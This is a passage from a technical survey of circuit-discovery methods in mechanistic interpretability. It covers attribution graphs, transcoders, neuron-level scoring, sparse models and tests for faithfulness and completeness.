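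On GPT-2 small, the smaller circuits are somewhat less faithful to the full model. For IOI, the KL divergence from the full model is 0.466, compared with 0.169 for Edge Pruning, though the circuit picks the right name slightly more often (95.8% against 95.2%). On Greater-Than, the divergences are almost equal. The gap on IOI may arise because the training objective also rewards a large margin for the right answer, which would favor dropping the Negative Name Movers, since these heads reduce that margin. The circuit's logit difference is 5.01, well above the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured for the full model on their own prompts.

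Searching all levels together can still leave the fine levels poorly searched. The Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 XL keeps four attention blocks with all 25 heads in each, although nine heads were enough in GPT-2 small. Haider and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the computation is highly localised. It could also mean that the block masks did all the pruning and the head masks did none.

The masks identify the components the circuit needs but not the connections between them, so Haider and colleagues tried adding a stage that prunes connections. On IOI, this raised the share of connections removed from 93.4% to 97.1%, while accuracy fell from 98.4% to 96.1%. The added stage needed only 1.3 GB of extra memory because most components had already been removed.

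### Token positions as a choice of granularity

A head is also a coarse unit when researchers treat it as one component at every token. Most automated methods do this, adding up a connection's scores over all positions before ranking it. Haklay and colleagues use an example with three connections and two positions to show how this can go wrong.

| Connection | Score at position 1 | Score at position 2 | Sum |
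|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | −10 | 12 | 2 |

Connection A matters most at both positions but comes last in the ranking. Taking absolute values before adding would solve this, but a connection with a small effect at many tokens could still outrank one with a large effect at a single token.

Both problems occur in practice. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Haklay and colleagues listed the top 1% of connections twice, once letting scores cancel across positions and once preventing it. The two lists differed by 17.1%, while lists made by the same method from different samples of prompts differed by only 3.9%. Ranking connections by their largest score at any position, instead of the total, changed the list by a similar amount.

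A position-blind circuit also has to include each of its connections at every token, even if the connection matters at only one. On the Greater-Than task, position-aware circuits reached similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer connections, when a connection is counted once for each position where it is included.

Finding such circuits also requires scoring the links that attention creates between tokens. Haklay and colleagues replace one query, key or value at one token, recompute the attention head's output exactly, and use a gradient to estimate the effect on the final answer.

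Separate positions create a new difficulty when prompts vary in length, because the fifth token of one prompt may have nothing to do with the fifth token of another. The solution that Haklay and colleagues propose is a dataset schema, which divides every prompt into the same ordered list of labelled spans. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both fill the span for the event, although one is longer. For the IOI prompt about Mary and John, their hand-written schema is:

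| Span | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Prefix | When |
| Indirect object | Mary |
| And | and |
| First mention of the subject | John |
| Next word | went |
| First action | to the store, |
| Second mention of the subject | John |
| Second action | gave a drink |
| To | to |

The schema reduces 14 token positions to nine spans. Connections within a position fall from 454,874 to 292,419, and a head's possible routes between positions fall from 105 to 45. The saving grows with prompt length, since a 100-token prompt divided into nine spans would also have 45 routes instead of 5,050. The method still scores every connection between individual tokens, then adds up the scores within each pair of spans and averages over prompts. The schema therefore reduces the number of candidate circuits more than it reduces the work of scoring.

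Adding up scores within a span can also bring back the original problem on a smaller scale, because opposite effects inside the span still cancel, so the choice of spans matters. For Greater-Than, Haklay and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a schema from examples, and it put all four digits of the starting year into one span. But the task depends on the last two digits, and small circuits based on this schema were less faithful than those based on a human one. When they also marked the tokens that most influenced GPT-2's answer, Claude split the year into two pairs of digits, as the human schema did, and the difference in faithfulness largely disappeared.

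A schema also requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt, so IOI prompts that mention John before Mary need a separate schema and search from those that mention Mary first. A single span covering both names would allow one search for both orders, but it would mix the signals from the two names, which the model has to distinguish.

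## Can circuits be searched for at the level of single neurons or learned features?

Researchers can search for circuits at the level of single neurons, at least for simple behaviours. Arora and colleagues reproduced subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B almost perfectly with about 200 of its 458,752 MLP neurons. Many researchers had expected neuron circuits to be far larger and harder to read, so they built circuits from learned features instead.

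### Why neurons looked like a poor unit

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

For example, four neurons can represent six concepts if each concept activates a different pair. This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But each neuron responds to three concepts, so its activation alone doesn't show which one is present. A circuit for one concept has to include two neurons, each of which also represents two other concepts that are unrelated to the behaviour.

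A sparse autoencoder trained on these neurons would ideally learn six features, one per concept. This lengthens the list of candidates, but only one feature is active at a time.

The same trade-off is much larger in real models. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a set of features trained on GPT-2 small. About 79 features are active at once, presumably at each token and across all layers.

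| | MLP neurons | Goodfire's features |
|---|---|---|
| Number in GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 589,824 |
| Pairs in different layers | 623 million | 159 billion |
| Active at one token | Nearly all | About 79 |
| Pairs active at one token | Up to 623 million | Up to about 3,000 |

Searching across every possible prompt involves 256 times as many pairs of features as pairs of neurons. On a single prompt, there are far fewer pairs of features to search, because every feature that is inactive on that prompt can be ignored.

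### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues used this to find sparse feature circuits. They run the model on original and corrupted prompts and split its activations into features and error terms. Each feature's score is the change in its activation between the two prompts, multiplied by an average gradient (a form of integrated gradients). Features that score above a threshold form the circuit.

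Readable features let people edit a circuit by hand. In a method called SHIFT, Marks and colleagues start with a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies but has learned to rely on gender. A person reads through the circuit's features and switches off those related to gender, which makes the classifier more accurate on balanced data.

Sparse feature circuits can still be very large. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) object in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that these circuits need thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour.

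The connections between features are also hard to measure exactly. A sparse autoencoder splits up the activations at one point in the model but leaves the MLP blocks unchanged. If one feature comes before an MLP block and another after it, the first influences the second through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the strength of that influence depends on the rest of the prompt.

### Transcoders

A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting the MLP block's output from the block's input, as a sum of a few active features. When a researcher replaces the block with a transcoder, one feature's direct influence on another no longer passes through the block's neurons. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) uses transcoders together with sparse autoencoders to make the graph linear, except for the part of attention that sets how much weight each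 head gives to each token position.

Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, use a cross-layer version. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. In their notation, the features at layer ℓ and the predicted MLP output are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ)),

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ),

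where x(ℓ) is the residual stream and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the gap between ŷ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty for having many active features.

Writing to several layers makes the circuits shorter, because a single feature can supply the same information to all later layers.

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced all the MLP blocks of the 18-layer model with its largest transcoder, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts that were easy for the original model or that it got wrong. They therefore don't use the transcoder alone to explain a prompt.

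### How an attribution graph is built

Ameisen and colleagues build attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt contribute to each other and to the output.

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record which transcoder features are active at each token.
2. Freeze the attention weights and the normalisation factors at their values from this run.
3. At each layer and token, add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. The combined model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
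4. Calculate the contribution of every active feature, input token and error term to every later active feature and to the output.
5. Prune the graph.

The contribution from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the total weight of all the linear routes between them, through attention heads or directly along the residual stream. The contributions add up to the target's value before its threshold. Suppose one feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, another has an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.2, and an error term contributes 0.3. The total is 1.5 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.4, so the target is active if its threshold is 1.

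This formula is also why the graph can leave out inactive features. An inactive feature has an activation of 0, so it contributes nothing to any target, however large its weights are.

Even so, the graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections. Pruning keeps the nodes and connections that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. With the default settings, it typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group similar features by hand and trace the main paths.

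Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote its word's first letter, and all three meet at features that promote "DAG".

### What the graph leaves out

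An error term has connections to later features but none from earlier ones. In the example above, 0.3 of the target's total of 1.4 comes from an error term, and the graph doesn't show what produced it. Adding error terms makes the output match exactly, but this doesn't mean the features explain the whole computation.

Freezing the attention weights is a more serious limitation, because the graph shows what information a head moves between tokens but not why it attends to one token instead of another. The word "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend. This method would be particularly poorly suited to the IOI circuit, whose S-Inhibition heads work by changing where the Name Movers attend.

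Leaving out inactive features can also hide suppression. If the second feature in the example had contributed −2 instead of −0.4, the target would have been inactive, so both the target and the connection that suppressed it would have been missing from the graph.

The transcoder may also have learned a different mechanism from the model's own. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's activation in the original model and see whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. The responses mostly match the predictions.

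Goodfire compared the features with a mechanism that other researchers had already found in GPT-2 small, in which certain MLP neurons perform the Greater-Than task by suppressing years before the start of a war and promoting later ones. Goodfire built a graph for one prompt, about a war that began in 1711. The most influential feature for the answer "18" promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year, so it would also wrongly favour 62 for a war that began in a year ending in 90. Another feature had an effect only for starting years ending in 06 to 14.

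The second feature shows a risk of searching one prompt at a time. Other features probably do the same job for other starting years, but a graph for 1711 doesn't include them if they are inactive on that prompt. A researcher who wants the circuit for the whole task has to combine graphs from many prompts.

The method has nevertheless spread quickly. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* builds such graphs for models with trained transcoders, and the interpretability website Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations.

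### Measuring neurons before the down-projection

Training millions of features takes a lot of compute, and Ameisen and colleagues say researchers can use ordinary MLP neurons in the same procedure instead. Arora and colleagues tested how much is lost by using neurons, and they argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are by measuring them in the wrong place.

An MLP block ends with the down-projection, a matrix that turns the hidden units' activations into the block's output. Earlier comparisons treated each coordinate of that output as a neuron, while Arora and colleagues use the hidden activations.

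Useful information is more likely to line up with individual neurons than with individual output coordinates, because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden activation separately. One neuron usually writes to nearly all the output coordinates, so a circuit made of coordinates might need thousands of them to capture what that neuron does.

The main test was subject–verb agreement, with four kinds of sentence. The corrupted prompt changes the subject from singular to plural or the reverse.

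| Sentence type | Prompt | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

Arora and colleagues scored the neurons of each type on 300 pairs of prompts and kept those with the highest scores. They then replaced the other neurons with their average values and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. When integrated gradients were used for scoring, circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features.

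### RelP

Changing the scoring method closed the remaining gap. RelP (relevance patching) gives each neuron v the score

RelP(v) = (v on the original prompt − v on the corrupted prompt) × ∂m/∂v,

where m is the difference between the two verbs' scores. This looks like ordinary attribution patching, but RelP calculates the gradient in a simplified copy of the model that treats some quantities as constants.

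| Operation | What RelP holds constant |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | The factor that it divides by |
| SiLU, the nonlinear function x × σ(x) | σ(x) |
| Attention | The attention weights |

The copy gives the same output as the original model, and only the gradients differ. Arora and colleagues test the resulting circuits on the original model, so the simplification affects which neurons they choose but not how they measure faithfulness.

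RelP needs one more rule because each hidden activation in Llama is a product of two values. Suppose the values are 3 and 2, and the constant factor is 1, so the activation is 6. The gradient is 2 for the first value and 3 for the second. Multiplying each value by its gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, twice the activation. The "half rule" divides these gradients by two, so the scores add up to 6. Without it, a score would double every time a path crossed an MLP block.

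RelP needs one backward pass, while the integrated gradients in these experiments needed ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons, or one in 2,300, were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two tokens as two nodes, so the number of different neurons may be lower. The advantage over MLP outputs also held in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and when the search used no corrupted versions of the prompts.

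The circuits consist only of MLP neurons, so the attention heads presumably ran as usual in these tests. In that case, the 200 neurons do not fully explain how the model makes the verb agree with its subject, especially when other words separate the two. Like attribution graphs, RelP holds the attention weights constant, so it does not measure a component's effect on where a head attends.

RelP has no clear advantage on larger components. In the *MIB* benchmark, whose circuits consist of heads and MLP blocks, RelP and plain edge attribution patching both had an average error of 0.08 on Llama 3.1, compared with 0.74 for a random ranking.

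Finding the connections was also harder than finding the neurons. Arora and colleagues kept the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, scored the connections between them, and needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. (They describe this as 10% of the candidates, although 1,000 neurons have only about 500,000 pairs.) So even a short list of neurons can leave a graph that is much too large to read.

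### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also looked at questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Anthropic researchers had already used cross-layer transcoders to find features for both steps.

The search on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct found 257 neurons with high scores for the Dallas question. From these, the researchers picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups, which match the categories Anthropic had found: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

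They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a chosen factor and checking the model's answer. This changed the top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. One "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 had a similar role across the dataset of 50 questions. Adjusting it alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

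The match with Anthropic's categories is weaker evidence than the steering results, because the researchers knew the categories when they chose 23 neurons out of 257. The steering shows that the groups affect the answer in the expected way, but it doesn't show what the other 234 neurons do. Arora and colleagues had also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand.

They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, so researchers need better ways to group and describe them. The code doesn't have to load a sparse autoencoder into memory, but it is slower than it could be because it calculates many gradients one after another.

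Whether learned features are worth training is still an open question. Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons whose low activations they had set to zero. Arora and colleagues object that this omits the most relevant comparison, running the same gradient-based tracing on neurons. Their own results cover a few behaviours, so learned features may still help with others. Arora and colleagues also suggest that newer MLP designs may make neurons sparser, which could explain why neurons looked worse in older models.

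### CircuitLasso: searching features by regression

If researchers use learned features, they need a way to connect them that takes little compute. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose one called CircuitLasso in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. It records activations on many prompts and looks for earlier components that help predict later ones, without patching or calculating gradients through the model.

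Let X contain the recorded activations, with one row per component. CircuitLasso looks for the matrix A that minimises

‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁,

where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of A. The first part measures how badly the components predict each other, and the second penalises connections. Any entry that would run backwards through the model stays at zero. An entry that isn't zero is a connection in the circuit.

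This kind of penalty, called the Lasso, removes weak connections entirely. When the predictors are uncorrelated and on the same scale, it moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount. If that amount is 0.1, a coefficient of 0.8 becomes 0.7 and one of 0.05 becomes 0.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on InterpBench, a set of small transformers whose circuits are known. The error in this table is the number of connections that differ from the known circuit, averaged over 17 tasks.

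| Method | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 34 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49 seconds |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16 seconds |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP-IG and three times as fast. Missed connections made up 81% of its mistakes. A nonlinear version had a slightly lower error of 2.84 but took 3.7 times as long.

When applied to sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small, the method found a chain of features for reflexive pronouns (words ending in "-self") running from layer 8 to layer 12. One step in the chain went from a feature for all such words to one for "himself". The method also connected a "hunger or thirst" feature in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues consider this connection spurious and think the two concepts probably just occur in the same sentences.

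Such mistakes are hard to avoid without interventions. GPT-2 small's dictionary has more than 29,000 features in each layer, and the search used 8,551 sentences. With more possible predictors than sentences, many sets of connections can fit the data equally well. If two features nearly always occur together, regression can't reliably identify which of them affects the next layer.

CircuitLasso may therefore be most useful as a quick first stage before patching. Yin and colleagues also used it in a profession-prediction task, where a person still decided which features to remove. On Gemma 2 9B, finding the features took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT. After they retrained the classifiers, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 96.9% with CircuitLasso and 96.0% with SHIFT. But they ranked the features of a single layer, so this experiment didn't test the connections between layers.

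### Training transformers with few weights

Changing how the model is trained can also make the search easier. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

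A neuron that could read from 2,000 coordinates of the residual stream would keep only about two of these inputs on average. The model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons, and a researcher tracing a neuron's inputs has only a few connections to follow.

Gao and colleagues then searched for circuits in 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions. Each node was a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single place where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. They counted every nonzero weight between two nodes as a connection.

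The pruning method gave each node a mask of either 0 or 1 and replaced nodes whose mask was 0 with their average activation on the training data. A mask that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so training used the slope of a smooth curve instead. It minimised both the prediction error on the task and the size of the circuit, usually until the circuit just reached a fixed target error.

The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task became much worse.

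One circuit closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another neuron in the same block is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

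The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so a researcher could plausibly find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. The circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two would be harder to find this way. Its six main channels have 283 connections, and other components that the researchers left out of their explanation have another 1,217.

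The bracket circuit can be used to predict mistakes in the full model. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, the same as one open bracket in five. The model should therefore misclassify a long nested list as flat, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it misclassify a flat list as nested. Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions.

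### The cost of sparse models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves both, but Gao and colleagues haven't been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to interpret. They don't expect this method to produce frontier models.

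Automatic pruning also left some unnecessary nodes, which the researchers removed by hand. Each of the three circuits they interpreted took one researcher about a day.

To learn about ordinary models, researchers trained sparse models alongside "bridges", which translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an ordinary one. They trained the bridges so that a run could switch between the models partway through and still produce similar predictions. They could then change a node in the sparse model and apply the corresponding change to the ordinary model.

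In a four-layer model, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These early results from two tasks in one small model suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but not that they use the same circuits.

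*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) instead retrains existing models with up to 7 billion parameters so that their heads attend to fewer tokens. The retrained models kept less than 0.5% of the attention links between tokens and maintained their performance on the pretraining data. Their circuits were much simpler, but the original models may have performed the same tasks differently.

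### Searching a small set of weight patterns

A search can also use patterns in the weights as its units. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) do this in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, for tasks where a model must find and continue a pattern in its input. They write each attention head's query–key matrix, which determines where the head attends, as a weighted sum of simple actions.

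For a two-layer model with one attention head per layer, there are four such actions: match a token with itself, match it with a memorised partner, match a position with itself, and match a position with the one before it.

| Part of the model | Possible combinations | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| First head | 4 actions | 4 |
| Second head | 4 actions, with the query and the key each taken from the input or from the first head's output | 16 |
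| Output | 2 token actions, each reading one of 4 combinations of earlier heads | 8 |

The 28 patterns have 2^28, or about 268 million, subsets. At 1,000 tests a second, a researcher could try them all in about three days. Musat and colleagues use a faster method, which expresses the trained weights in terms of the patterns and removes the patterns that don't affect performance.

An induction head needs only three of the 28 patterns: one for the previous-token head, one for matching the current token with what that head recorded, and one for the output. A fourth pattern lets the model answer from memorised pairs of tokens instead. When the researchers restricted training to these four patterns, the model learned much as it did without the restriction.

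In deeper models trained on a task with two lookups, the search found small additional patterns that slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. A search over whole heads could not have found these patterns, because they are parts of heads already in the circuit.

Under some simplifying assumptions, Musat and colleagues prove that a model whose weights consist of these patterns will keep that form throughout training. They don't prove that a model with random starting weights will reach this form, although the weights moved towards it in their experiments. The models they searched have no MLP blocks and learned only artificial tasks.

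The number of patterns also grows quickly with the size of the model. With H heads per layer, a head in layer ℓ has 4(H + 1)^(2(ℓ − 1)) patterns, because its query and key can each use the output of many combinations of earlier heads. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, a head in the last layer has about 10^25 patterns, far more than the 589,824 entries in its query–key matrix.

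## How can one tell whether a narrowed search has missed part of the mechanism?

No single check can rule out that a narrowed search has missed part of the mechanism. The usual check, faithfulness, measures whether the parts the search kept are enough to produce the behaviour, but it doesn't detect other parts that could also produce it. To find those, a researcher has to remove pieces of the circuit from the full model and see whether other parts produce the behaviour instead, or repeat some of the search without the restriction.

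### A faithful circuit without its backup

Suppose a model has three components.

- S detects the clue in the prompt. Its value is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.
- P writes the answer: P = 3S.
- B supplies whatever P fails to write: B = max(0, 3S − P).

The margin in favour of the right answer is P + B. A restricted search never considers B, perhaps because the researcher excluded its layer, and returns the circuit {S, P}. In the table, every component that isn't running normally is set to 0, its value on the corrupted prompt.

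| Components running normally | S | P | B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full model | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Only the circuit {S, P} | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Everything except the circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything except P | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the circuit, without P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit has a faithfulness of 1, and its completeness is also perfect because the margin falls to 0 without it. Removing S disables both P and B, so B goes unnoticed. Only the last two rows show that the circuit is missing something, because the model still works without P but the circuit doesn't. Wang and colleagues proposed this stricter test for the IOI circuit, but it is difficult to know which piece to remove.

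### Faithfulness on new prompts

Measuring faithfulness on held-out prompts shows whether a circuit depends on accidents of the prompts used to find it. The check is more demanding if the new prompts differ in kind from the old ones. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits that copy a sequence of words, using common words in some searches and rarer words in others. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but those found on common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The common-word circuits were smaller, so they probably lacked connections that rarer words need, and testing them only on other common words would not have shown this.

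The result also depends on what the researcher switches off. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the selected connections. For a small set of selected connections in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was about 12% when only those were kept and about 97% when all the outgoing connections were kept. Keeping them all can therefore hide nearly everything that a search over connections has missed.

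### Removing the circuit and holding the rest still

Removing the circuit can reveal a backup that works independently of it. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measure the share of the behaviour that disappears when the circuit is removed. They call this share "kill", and it equals one minus the completeness score. A low value means that something outside the circuit can still do the task.

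If removing a circuit destroys much of a behaviour, that may only mean that the circuit contains something every task needs. A second, "net" score accounts for this by subtracting the average damage to other tasks. If removing a circuit destroys 90% of the behaviour being studied and an average of 40% of the other behaviours, its net score is 0.5.

They also tried to stop backups from distorting the search. In GPT-2 small, patching gave the Name Movers a score of 0.14 and their backups 0.74, so a ranking would have put the backups first. They then repeated the test while holding random sets of later components at their normal values, so these components couldn't react to the patch. Averaged over many sets, the Name Movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. In the three-component example, holding B at 0 while patching P would show P's full effect of 3.

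Holding B fixed reveals the importance of P, but a search also needs to find B. JuntaLearner, the search method that Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose, patches sets of heads together and learns which heads to include. It starts with large sets, which are more likely to contain both a component and its backup, and gradually shrinks them. On all three models they tested, this worked better than patching one head at a time throughout. But these experiments searched only attention heads, so they couldn't find a backup in an MLP block.

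### Random circuits and known circuits

Comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size shows whether the search did better than chance. Each of the 75 copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found outperformed 100 random circuits. However, most random selections of connections don't even form a working route from input to output, so a circuit can easily pass this test while lacking half the mechanism.

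Testing a search on a circuit that researchers already know is a more direct way to check for omissions, since it shows which known parts the search failed to find. But success on one task may not carry over to another. The search method in *IBCircuit* (2026) recovered the hand-found IOI circuit better than ACDC and other methods, but did worse than ACDC on Greater-Than. And if the people who found a circuit by hand missed a component, a search that finds it gets a lower score for doing so.

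Models with a built-in circuit avoid this problem, but they are small and may have less redundancy than models trained on ordinary text. A narrowed search that misses nothing in these models could therefore still miss a backup part of the mechanism in a language model.

### Lifting the restriction on a sample

A researcher can also test a random sample of what the restriction excluded. Suppose a search of GPT-2 XL's neurons covers only adjacent layers, which leaves out about 44 billion possible connections. The researcher tests 3,000 of these at random and finds that none matter. This gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the excluded connections matter, because if the share were any higher, the chance of finding none would be below 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. But up to 44 million of the excluded connections could still matter, far more than a typical circuit contains.

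Testing the excluded connections in blocks covers many more of them. GPT-2 XL has 1,081 pairs of non-adjacent layers, and one patch can replace all the connections between two layers. At 1,000 tests a second, checking every pair takes about a second. Any pair that changes the output deserves a closer search. This method will still miss effects that cancel within a block. It will also miss backup components unless the researcher first removes the main components of the circuit.

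One can also run the unrestricted search on a few prompts, or on a smaller model of the same family, and count how many of the connections it finds the narrowed search would have excluded. This tests the restriction directly, but the result carries over only if the remaining prompts or the larger model behave the same way.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned several of these checks into statistical tests. The three strictest were:

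- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers had added at random.

Independence is the most useful of these for finding omissions. Suppose removing a circuit lowers the average margin to zero, which suggests that nothing is left, but the remaining model still does best on the same prompts as the full model. Some information about the task must then be travelling outside the circuit.

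Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from small transformers compiled from known programs and behaved largely as an ideal circuit should. Researchers had found the other four by hand in trained models. In small models, a circuit for induction passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The two GPT-2 small circuits, for IOI and Greater-Than, failed all three tests.

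The usual reference circuits are imperfect because they are not minimal. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and 50% of those in the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. A narrowed search may be right to leave these connections out.

Shi and colleagues also ran easier tests, which compare each circuit with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model, so they were clearly not arbitrary. But on both tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than patching the entire model with values from corrupted prompts. This didn't happen when the replacement values were zeros, so Shi and colleagues warn against judging a circuit only by the damage from removing it.

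Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weaker evidence than failing it. A pass means only that the test found no significant discrepancy, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss a real one.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) in 2025 so that researchers could compare search methods on the same tasks, prompts and scores. Its circuit track covers four kinds of task:

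- IOI
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt
- grade-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), in an easy and a hard set

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, each tested only on tasks where it is at least 75% accurate. A private test set contains IOI names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

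Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. *MIB* plots their faithfulness f against the share of connections kept, k, and calculates two scores:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1.

CMD (circuit–model distance) is more relevant to omissions than CPR (circuit performance ratio). Any difference from the model increases CMD, so 0 is best. CPR increases as a circuit does the task better, even if it outperforms the model, so a search can raise CPR by dropping components that work against the behaviour.

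The table gives some of the results, including two entries from the competition that *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes. The last column shows how well each method recovered a built-in IOI circuit, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen | CMD: multiple choice, Qwen | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | Built-in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | – | 0.44 |
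| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 2.30 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | 0.74 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | – |
| Filtering by stable sign | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | – |

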